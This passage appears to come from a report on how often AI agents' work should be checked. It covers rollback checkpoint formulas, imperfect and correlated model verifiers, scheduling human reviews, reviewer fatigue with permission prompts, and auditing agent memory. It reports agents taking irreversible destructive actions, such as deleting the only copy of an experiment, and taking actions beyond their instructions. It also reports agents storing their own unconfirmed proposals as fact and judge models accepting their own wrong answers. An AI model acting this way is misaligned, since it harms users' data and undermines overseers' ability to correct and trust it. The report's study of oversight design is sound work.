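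These figures exclude all runs in which agents repaired their errors and succeeded. A model also produced the annotations, although the step it marked as the start of the fault was within one step of a human label in 52 of the 88 runs.

Wang and colleagues also cite *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that the first error in a coding run typically came early and its symptoms much later. The study covered 1,794 runs, using seven models and three harnesses on tasks in a command-line terminal. Its timings come from the 1,184 runs that failed and are for the decisive error, which settled the outcome but was not always the first. Half of the failed runs had made that error by step 7, half were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half showed a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

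In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23.

In the median failed run, only one step separated the decisive error from the point of no return. Zhao, Li and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if the agent never recovered by its own efforts, but a harness can still restore an earlier state if it saved one. Late detection therefore wastes work without necessarily losing the task, so the short gap does not by itself justify a check at almost every step.

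Agents also repair many errors themselves. In the same study, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and found that recovery depends on the feedback the agent gets. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks, where failing tests expose errors, but only 19% of computer-use tasks. Among the failed runs in these two areas, 84% ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Added checks are therefore likely to help most on tasks without their own tests.

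### The checkpoint law

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best number of steps between checks. In its model, a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and an error stays until a rollback removes it. The harness checks the state every k steps. If the state fails the check, the harness discards all the steps since the last state that passed and tries again from there. The check finds every error and uses the equivalent of c_v model calls, while each step uses one call.

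One attempt at a segment costs k + c_v. It succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the harness needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. With n/k segments, the expected cost of the task is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c_v)(1 − ε)^(−k)

To find the best interval, write β = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare. The logarithm of the cost per step is then ln(1 + c_v/k) + βk. Its derivative is zero when

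k² + c_v k = c_v/β

and the positive solution is

k* = ½(√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v)

If errors are rare and checks don't take too many resources, the optimal number of steps between checks is approximately √(c_v/ε), the same square-root rule as for verified checkpoints in long computations.

The table applies the law to a 16-step task with ε = 0.0489, the rate in one of the paper's experiments, and a check that takes as much work as one step.

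| Steps between checks | Cost of one attempt | Average attempts per segment | Total cost in calls | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 33.6 | 1.38 times |
| 4 | 5 | 1.22 | 24.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.49 | 26.9 | 1.10 times |
| 16 | 17 | 2.23 | 37.9 | 1.55 times |

The formula gives k* = 4.0. Without checks, the task would take only 16 calls but would end in the wrong state 55% of the time. More reliable agents need fewer checks. If an agent makes one error in 100 steps, the best interval is 9 or 10 steps, and if it makes one in 1,000, the best interval is about 31.

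### Tests with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At each step, the model had to multiply a 16-digit number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. They estimated the error rate on one set of problems and made their forecasts before running the model on new problems. When they checked every four steps and counted each check as one call, they forecast 24.4 calls and measured 24.2, with a 95% interval of 22.3 to 26.3.

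They repeated the comparison with checks that took 1, 4 and 16 calls. The tested intervals that used the fewest calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. The match for 16-call checks is only weak evidence for the formula, which predicts almost the same number of calls for an interval of 8 steps (71.7) as for 16 (71.4).

They also compared several ways of making the agent reliable, including majority votes over repeated answers, a check by the model after every step, and rollback. They used a decision rule fixed in advance to choose the method that would need the fewest calls while failing in no more than 10% of chains. The rule selected rollback every four steps. On 100 new chains, this method failed once and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast, and no other method met the target with fewer calls. A perfect check with unlimited retries would never fail,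 so the comparison must have departed from the law, perhaps by limiting retries.

The task and its verifier are very artificial. The constants are public, so an ordinary program can combine four steps into one formula and calculate the correct answer. The same program could do the whole task without a language model. Zhao, Guo and colleagues did not count this computation as a model call, and they assumed a value for the resources each check uses. Their tests support the law's arithmetic for a real model's errors under a nearly ideal check, but an agent that repairs software or books travel seldom has such a check.

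A second experiment used 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each answer fed into the next problem. The model got 65 final answers right when it worked through each chain in one call, and 67 when it worked step by step with the full history. It got all 70 right when it was given only the information each step needed and also checked every answer before moving on. The differences are small, and the last method changed both the prompts and the checking, so the checks may not explain all of the improvement.

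### Check costs with and without a fixed part

The law assumes that a check costs the same however many steps it covers. This is reasonable for a check that examines only the final state, such as a fixed set of software tests. But a verifier model that reads a record of every step costs more to run on a longer segment.

Suppose checking k steps costs vk, with no fixed cost per check. The expected cost per step is then (1 + v)(1 − ε)^(−k), which rises with k, so the best policy is to check every step. Checking less often saves nothing on checks and raises the cost of each failure.

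In practice, part of the compute for each check is usually fixed, because the verifier has to read its instructions and the task description each time. If a check after k steps uses as much compute as v + ηk calls, Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that the formula for k* still holds with v/(1 + η) in place of c_v. In the example above, adding half a call per step to a fixed part of one call shortens the best interval only from 4.0 steps to 3.3. If the fixed part were 0.05 calls, the best interval would be one step.

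If a verifier rereads the entire run at each check, the work per check depends on the length of the run so far rather than the number of steps since the last check. The law therefore treats it as a fixed cost that grows during the run. If reading each earlier step takes 0.01 calls, a check at step 100 takes one call and a check at step 400 takes four. The best gap between checks would widen from about four steps to about seven, even though the agent's error rate had not changed. A designer can avoid this by giving the verifier only the last verified state and the steps since then, provided that these contain enough to judge the work.

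### Verifiers that miss errors

Real verifiers are far from perfect. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in completed runs. The best scores were 26.8% on failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% on failed computer-use runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether it was already beyond recovery. The model identified 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the requirements. Its false-alarm rate early in successful runs was 2% to 3%.

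Newer models may do better, and training also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to find mistakes, and it outperformed the six much larger models. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues extend their theory to imperfect checks at each step. Let p_a be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step and p_r the chance that it rejects a right one. The harness runs t checks on each step, accepts the step only if all t pass, and otherwise asks the model to try again. An attempt is right and accepted with probability a = (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t, and wrong and accepted with probability b = εp_a^t. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

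q = b/(a + b)

and each accepted step costs (1 + tc_v)/(a + b) on average.

This formula assumes that repeated checks miss errors independently. If the verifier misses the same errors every time, b stays at εp_a no matter how many checks the harness runs. The table uses the 16-step task with ε = 0.0489, a verifier that misses 70% of errors and rejects 3% of correct steps, and checks that each take one call.

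| Checks per step | Wrong result if misses are random | Wrong result if the same errors are always missed | Approximate cost in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 16 |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 33 |
| 3 | 26% | 46% | 71–72 |
| 5 | 15% | 48% | 113–116 |

In the third column, repeated checks make the result slightly worse, because they reject more correct steps without rejecting any more wrong ones. A designer should therefore measure whether repeated checks catch new errors before adding them. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's chance of accepting an answer in its own checks depended on the particular answer, so those checks either fell between the two extremes or did not fit the simple model.

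Combining weak and strong checks can take fewer calls than using either alone. In one of the paper's examples, 5% of steps go wrong. A weak check uses the equivalent of 0.2 calls, misses 1% of errors and rejects 5% of correct steps, while a perfect check uses two calls. With only the perfect check, the best policy is to run it about every five steps, for a total of 1.81 calls per step. With only the weak check, the agent has to run it twice per step to meet the target reliability, for a total of 1.63 calls per step. Running one weak check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps reduces the total to 1.41 calls per step. This combination works like the partial and full checks in long computations.

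If the check is imperfect, some saved states may be wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a harness that keeps several checkpoints and tells a model to choose one to restore, avoiding any state that already contains the cause of the failure. The model also sees how often the harness has restored each checkpoint without success.

### Verifiers that share the agent's mistakes

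The simplest way to build a verifier is to ask the agent's own model to check its work, but the model may repeat the reasoning that led to the error. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in fresh conversations that did not reveal which model had written the answer. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot.

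Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If m judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this is about 3.5, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 4.8. Shared errors limit a panel of judges in the same way that common-cause faults limit a pair of shutdown valves.

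A different model can be a better verifier. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking agents' work against a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a 52.2% overlap between reviewers using the same model, but it measured overlap in the problems they reported, not in their mistakes. A low overlap also doesn't prove that verifiers make mistakes independently. If two verifiers each made mistakes on a tenth of the items, independent mistakes would overlap by only about 5%.

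A verifier's success also depends on what it can examine. *VeriHarness* (2026) used the agent's own model as the verifier but gave it a workspace, tools for gathering evidence and reusable instructions for checking. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in both roles, checking and revising the work raised scores on two benchmarks by 6.7 and 8.9 points over a single attempt. This fits with Wang and colleagues, who judged that an independent reader could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs from evidence the agents had ignored. They did not rerun the agents with such a reader, so the true number may be lower.

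### Error rates that change during a run

The law also assumes that every step has the same chance of going wrong, but Rahman and colleagues found that a step was much more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In software engineering, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

This clustering is less of a problem for the law than it seems, because one error is enough to make a segment fail. The law therefore depends on the rate at which errors begin, which is close to 3.0% and 5.3%. If a check takes one call, the best intervals are about five and four steps. These rates imply that about 5% and 11% of all steps are wrong in a long run. A designer who used those shares instead would check every four steps and every two or three, adding checks to catch errors that had mostly followed from earlier ones.

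Differences in error rate between correct states are more serious, because a retry has to repeat the same difficult step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between states even in their simple arithmetic task. Suppose nine steps in ten have an error rate of 1% and the tenth has a rate of 40%, for an average of 4.9%. With checks every four steps, a 16-step task takes an expected 26.8 calls, about 10% more than if every step had the average rate. With a single check at the end, it takes 54.7 calls, 44% more than with uniform error rates. Uneven error rates are therefore a reason to check more often, or to check just after each difficult step.

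Zhao, Guo and colleagues also prove that if the chance of a new error always lies between two known limits, the expected number of calls lies between the law's results for those limits, even if the errors aren't independent. These bounds are useful only if the limits are close together. With limits of 1% and 40%, the expected number of calls for the same task with checks every four steps could be anywhere from 21 to 154.

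Some errors will recur on every retry. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to the state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. In such cases, the harness has to give the agent a description of what went wrong, or change the plan, before retrying.

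### Fixed intervals and warning signs

Few experiments have compared checking intervals on realistic tasks. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared checking every five steps with checking only when the agent stopped. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, checking every five steps raised the success rate from 23.4% to 24.3% with a basic verifier and from 24.9% to 26.5% with a better one. On a web benchmark, it added less than one percentage point with either verifier, while switching to the better verifier added about eight. An operator with a poor verifier may therefore gain more by improving it than by using it more often.

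*Agentic Robot* (2025) tested checks every 10, 20 and 50 steps on simulated robot tasks. On long tasks, checking every 50 steps instead of every 20 lowered the success rate from 61.8% to 55.8%. Checking every 10 steps took more time and brought no further benefit.

Keller's rule for ageing devices would put more checks where errors are more likely, and some harnesses do something similar. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small model do the routine work while two even smaller programs monitor its recent reasoning and actions. If one program detects signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated clicks, it hands control to a stronger model. When the other detects that a stage of the task is complete, a stronger model compares the screen with the user's goal. This system did better than checks at fixed intervals and cost less.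 It also cost up to 74.6% less than using the stronger model throughout, with similar success.

Many agent errors look correct at the time, so they give no warning sign that could trigger a check. The completed-stage check can still catch them because it runs whether or not the agent's behaviour looks suspicious. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* combines the two approaches differently, using a harness that reviews the agent on a schedule and brings the next review forward if the current one suggests trouble. The harness can therefore catch problems that the agent has not reported.

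### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Rollback works only if the harness can restore everything the agent has changed. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases, and 75% of them were irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

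A check after an irreversible action comes too late, however accurate it is. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 4.89% per step and a perfect check every four steps, and that it takes an irreversible action at a random point in a segment. The chance that it has made an error by then, counting the action itself, is about 12%. The check will find the error and restore the agent's earlier state, but the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. The harness should therefore check immediately before each irreversible action, whatever the interval for ordinary steps.

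*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness that holds external actions in a staging buffer and releases them only after a check, which reduced irreversible mistakes. According to the paper, deleting steps from the agent's conversation does not reverse changes to files. The harness also needs a saved copy of the files and running programs, and it must remove the abandoned work from any memory the agent could read later.

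Even a correct action can cause harm if a rollback makes the agent repeat it. If an agent pays a bill and the harness crashes before recording the payment, the restored agent may pay again. If the harness records the payment first and crashes before the agent pays, the agent may never pay. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested both orders by interrupting agents between the two operations. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first, so changing the order does not solve the problem.

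Ordinary software often prevents duplicate payments by giving each request a label and ignoring any repeat with the same label. This assumes that a restarted program sends the same request again. *ACRFence* (2026) found that language-model agents write different requests after a restore, which the duplicate check can miss. It proposes having another model compare the meaning of each new request with the recorded ones, though that model could also make mistakes. A safer harness would keep a record of external actions where a rollback can't erase it, and check that record before the agent acts again.

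## When people should check an agent's work

Many AI agents depend on a person to catch their mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. People can judge work that has no automatic test, but their time is expensive and their attention fades. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a way to schedule a person's checks so that the task takes as little time as possible.

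### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three existing agents. Each person gave the agents five tasks: planning travel, filling a shopping cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task and checked the others only at the end.

Most participants worked in the same order. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while the agent repeated the work from that point (redo). All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

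Some trials departed from this pattern. Two people who knew Overcooked well skipped straight to the key moments, and in two invoice trials participants repaired the file themselves. In five trials participants failed to identify an error. Two involved hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, participants could tell that the game had gone badly but couldn't tell where, because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

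Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no more attractive, and one participant said they would "rather do it myself".

### Placing checks by working backwards

The model covers a task of N steps, where step m succeeds with probability p_m. After a mistake, every later state is wrong until someone corrects it. The person's checks are perfect, and a passed check verifies all the steps before it.

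Let V(i) be the lowest expected time still to come once the person has verified the first i steps, and T(i, j) the expected time if the next check comes after step j. Zhou and colleagues allow the times for confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing to differ between steps. If they are the same for every step, the recurrence is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ q(i, m)·[(m − i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1)·t_redo + V(m − 1)]

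where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j succeed, and q(i, m) is the probability that the first mistake among them is at step m.

The person always spends time confirming whether the work is right. If it is, they continue from step j. If the first mistake was at step m, they inspect each step up to m, explain the correction and wait while the agent repeats steps m to j. The steps before m are now verified, so the expected time from there is V(m − 1).

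The best next check is the j that gives the smallest T(i, j), and that smallest value is V(i). Since V(N) = 0, a computer can start at the last step and work backwards, a method called dynamic programming. When the first unchecked step fails, the person is back where they started, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation. Moving that term to the left and dividing by p_(i+1) isolates V(i).

### A four-step example

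Suppose that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 and running one step takes 20. Steps 1, 2 and 4 each succeed 95% of the time, but step 3 only 60%. We can leave out the time spent explaining corrections, because every mistake needs a correction wherever the checks are.

With only step 4 left, V(3) = 10 + 0.05 × (3 + 20 + V(3)), so V(3) is 11.7 seconds. With steps 3 and 4 left, checking after each gives 43.7 seconds, while checking only after step 4 gives 47.2, so checking straight after the risky step is better. Repeating the calculation back to the start shows that the best schedule has checks after steps 3 and 4.

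The table compares this with other schedules. The last column is for a task in which each of the four steps succeeds 85% of the time, which gives nearly the same chance of a run without mistakes. The figures leave out the 80 seconds of the first run.

| Checks after steps | Step 3 is risky | All steps equally reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.6 seconds | 56.9 seconds |
| 2 and 4 | 61.9 seconds | 51.3 seconds |
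| 3 and 4 | 52.9 seconds | 55.2 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 67.2 seconds | 63.3 seconds |

Evenly spaced checks are best when the steps are equally reliable, as in the fixed-interval law for agents. When step 3 is the most likely to fail, the even schedule is worse than a single check at the end, because its extra check comes just before that step.

In the recurrence, a corrected step has the same chance of failing as before, which is too high if the person's instructions help. If corrections always worked, all four totals for the risky task would fall, but their order would stay the same.

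Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, where the best schedule had more checks among those four. In another simulation, each confirmation took longer than the one before, and the best schedule spaced them further apart towards the end.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedules with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent in three tasks: shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and Overcooked (16 steps). Each person did every task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with only a final check. The content differed between the two trials, but the mistake was planted at the same point. A seventh trial had no mistake, so participants would not always expect one.

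| Task | Time with intermediate checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 225 seconds | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 216 seconds | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 265 seconds | 15.64% |
| All tasks | 229 seconds | 13.54% |

Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single final check. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The comparison covers only trials with a mistake. In a run without one, extra checks can only add time.

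Most of the time that intermediate checks saved was the agent's. The agent's work took up 78% of the average trial, and the reported percentages imply that the checks cut it by about 48 seconds. The checks also saved about 4 seconds of diagnosis but added about 17 seconds of confirming, so the person's own work rose from roughly 48 seconds per task to 60. This is better for someone who waits while the agent works, but worse for someone who does other work in the meantime. In another study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), most of the 12 participants in the first round wanted to do other work while the agent ran.

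Zhou and colleagues assumed a fixed running time for the agent of 20 seconds per step for shopping and 10 for the other tasks, and the same reliability for every step within a task, based on their own earlier runs. A designer would need new figures for a newer agent, because the schedule is sensitive to them. In a 16-step simulation, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step at 70% reliability, but only a final check at 99%. They took the times for confirming and diagnosing from a ten-person pilot and adjusted them during the study.

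Seven trials of the average length would take about 29 minutes, but sessions lasted about 15, so participants probably did not wait the whole time the agent was running. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people behave after a long wait.

It also cannot show that these checks were in the best places, because people tried only one alternative, a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues also simulated checks at random steps. With the right number of checks, random placement took only slightly longer on average than the calculated schedule. For tasks with similar steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

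### Attention under frequent requests

The model assumes that a person finds every mistake at every check, however many checks came before. Recent studies contradict this.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how people respond to permission prompts, which ask for approval before a coding agent runs a command. For each of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

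Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with automatic review. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of the prompts, because people who rush through prompts reach their fiftieth sooner. Still, even at its best, this check misses more than four fifths of obvious dangers, so its coverage is very low.

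Attention also depends on what people have found recently. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some of these mistakes made the supplied tests fail. Participants caught 28 of the 71 that did not. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

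When a silent mistake came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. This is a problem when people check reliable agents, since most checks find nothing. Feedback may help. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first-half results, though practice could also explain the rise.

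People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily check each one more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others first wrote rules about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the seven, mostly because they approved more of the unwanted actions when asked. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

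Some people switch off approval prompts that appear often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people can approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work, so a long record of approvals is weak evidence that a person trusts the agent.

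Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record of an agent's work so that users found errors faster. But the users' judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Such a display shortens each check without raising the share of errors it catches.

### The best interval when attention falls

Low coverage and falling coverage have opposite effects on the best interval. Suppose that a check costs c, mistakes begin at a rate ε per step, and each step taken with a hidden mistake costs w. If checks are k steps apart and each finds an existing mistake with probability r, a mistake stays hidden for k(1/r − 1/2) steps on average, as with proof tests whose misses are random. The best interval is then

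k = √(c/(εw(1/r − 1/2)))

With r = 1 this is the square-root rule, and with r = 0.5 the interval is 58% as long as with r = 1. So a reviewer who misses half of all mistakes, no matter how often they check, should check more often than one who catches every mistake.

This no longer holds if frequent checking causes the misses. Suppose someone who checks every ten steps finds 80% of the mistakes present each time, so that a mistake stays hidden for 7.5 steps on average. Checking every five steps shortens that time only if the person still finds more than 50%. If coverage falls to 40%, mistakes stay hidden for ten steps on average. In general, halving the interval helps only if coverage stays far enough above 2r/(4 − r), where r is the original coverage, to justify the extra checks. The best interval can therefore be well above zero even if checks took no effort.

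Permission prompts need a different calculation, because the person sees each command only once, before it runs. If we take Anthropic's figures at face value and assume that people catch 17% of the dangerous commands they are shown when prompts are few and 5% when prompts are many, asking less often catches more in total as long as the selected prompts cover at least 29% of the dangerous commands. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending roughly two thirds of an agent's actions for review was safer than sending all of them. That result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so it illustrates the argument, but designers can't copy the two-thirds figure.

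To allow for fatigue, the dynamic program would have to track how many checks the person has done, as well as how far they have verified the work. It would also need the chance that a "verified" step is wrong. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a count of this kind to decide which cases in a series should go to a human expert. Their simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then tire, so each request changes the value of later ones. After the warm-up, each check takes time and also makes the next one less reliable. The best schedule would then have fewer checks, with a larger share of them just after risky steps.

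Even when people check an agent's work less often, they should still check before actions that a rollback cannot undo. Zhou and colleagues count only time, so their model gives these actions no special weight, and they suggest making the checks before them compulsory. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends human review before payments, messages and changes to records.

People may also review larger pieces of work more carefully than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, though, so these rates don't show that people find more of the mistakes in them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known mistakes and counting how many of them reviewers catch, which would measure this directly. Repeating the test at several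 checking frequencies would give a designer the values of r to use in the formula.

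## Auditing the memory and code that agents leave behind

When an agent finishes a task, most of its working state disappears, along with any errors in it. Its saved notes, rules, documents and code remain, and later runs start from them. Checks every few steps protect a single run, but a false note that gets past them can mislead every later run that reads it.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving this state than on governing, repairing or deleting it. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks the summary higher. An agent can also save a skill from one successful run and reuse it where it no longer fits.

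*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how stored errors can also multiply. An agent stores a faulty rule, and a later run follows it. The record of that run then contains the faulty actions, so when the agent draws lessons from the record, it may write the same rule again. Deleting the first rule does not remove the later copies.

The three researchers compared agents that kept the rules they had inferred with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. Discarding the rules raised the success rate in all four comparisons. The largest gain was from 26.7% to 54.7%, and the smallest from 92.7% to 96.0%. This fits the idea that errors get copied but doesn't prove it, because a faulty rule also does harm each time an agent reuses it directly. The experiments do not give a rate at which errors multiply.

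### How false entries get into memory

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, treat each memory as a conclusion that should follow from the conversation before it. They examined 400 memories that language models had written from two public collections of long conversations. The passages the model had cited were insufficient to support 42.5% of memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Liu and Zhao then searched the earlier conversation for more evidence and found support for about 60% of these cases, which left 17% to 21% of all the memories unsupported.

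Many such errors combine true facts into a false account. In one conversation, a woman hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The stored memory described her as already building the academy with her network's support. An auditor who checked each fact separately could easily miss the error.

An agent can also record its own suggestion as a fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents stored after making proposals that the user never acknowledged. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they kept as confirmed information.

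Checking each memory before saving it removes only some of these errors. Liu and Zhao had three models check 391 of the memories, of which 78 were unsupported. With the most detailed checking method, the models accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories and rejected 3% to 9% of the supported ones. Such a filter would reduce the unsupported share of the store from 20% to between 14% and 18%, so most of the errors would remain for a later audit to find.

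### OpenAI's recurring clean-ups

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that let Codex, the company's coding agent, write every line of a new software product. Work began in August 2025 with three engineers, and five months later the code had grown to about a million lines. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the existing code, so poor ones spread.

At first the engineers spent every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up. This did not keep pace with the agents' output, so they wrote down the rules they wanted the code to follow. These included using shared tools instead of writing new versions, and never guessing the structure of incoming data. Codex tasks now run in the background at regular intervals, scanning for code that breaks these rules and proposing small repairs. An engineer can review most repairs in under a minute.

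The team treats documentation the same way. A single large instruction file quickly filled with stale rules, so they replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to separate documents. Automatic tests check that these documents are current and correctly linked, and a recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for text that no longer matches the code.

Lopopolo does not give an exact interval for the scans, but reports that the team now catches bad patterns daily instead of letting them spread for days or weeks. This change fits the square-root rule, under which a clean-up that takes less of the engineers' time is worth doing more often. But the team did not calculate the interval or compare the project with a similar one on the old schedule, so the benefit of the new schedule is unknown.

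Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that the measures described concern the code's internal quality. She found no account of how the team verifies that the software does what it should. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The scans look for violations of written rules, so a bad pattern that no rule covers can keep spreading however often they run.

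### Helwig's health checks

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a research project of about 633,000 lines of code. The agent's memory includes an index of about 19,000 passages and 389 selected files. Small programs called hooks automatically save or retrieve memories at certain moments, such as the start of a session.

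Helwig worried most that part of this machinery could stop working while everyone still trusted it. Eleven checks therefore run at the start of every session, testing, for example, whether the index is up to date, whether every hook has run when it should, and whether the search system responds. They produce a single line that either reports that everything is working or names the fault and its remedy. Each result is decided by fixed rules, without a language model.

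Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, the harness logged 78,933 hook invocations and 85 failures, or about one in 930. All but one of the failures occurred in the first three weeks. The largest group of 34 involved the memory database, and another 20 came from text that Windows could not process in its default encoding. Repairs ended most of the problems, but four failures stopped for which Helwig could not identify a fix.

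A hook that fails during a session leaves a record at once, but nobody sees an alarm until the next session starts. The log covers 90 session boundaries in about 60 days, or about one every 16 hours. If they were evenly spaced, a failure would go unnoticed for about eight hours on average.

The eleven checks test only whether the system can store and find entries, so all of them can pass even when the memory is full of false ones.

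Helwig uses other methods to keep the contents accurate. After each session, the harness proposes decisions and failed approaches to remember, and the agent and its operator review them. They kept 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 failed approaches. Under a standing rule, the agent should also trust running code first, then facts established in the current session, then old documents and memories. If an old note mentions a function, the agent must search the code for it before building on the note.

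The checks run at the start of each session because that is convenient, and Helwig did not calculate an interval. Helwig also did not include a comparison period without the harness or measure how much time or computation it uses. A published plan is to switch the checks off for 14 days and measure how long faults then go unrepaired. This would help show whether the checks are useful, but not how often to run them, and too few faults might occur in 14 days to tell.

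### How copying changes the best interval

The square-root rule assumes that existing errors do not create new ones. The following model, devised for this report with invented numbers, illustrates what happens when they do.

Suppose that new errors arise at a rate r per day, and that each existing error produces copies at a rate g per day. If an audit has just removed every error, the number present t days later is

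n(t) = (r/g)(e^(gt) − 1) ≈ rt + rgt²/2

The average over an interval T between audits is therefore about

rT/2 + rgT²/6

The first term is the sawtooth average for independent errors, and the second comes from copying. If an audit costs c and each error costs w per day, the total cost per day is

c/T + w(rT/2 + rgT²/6)

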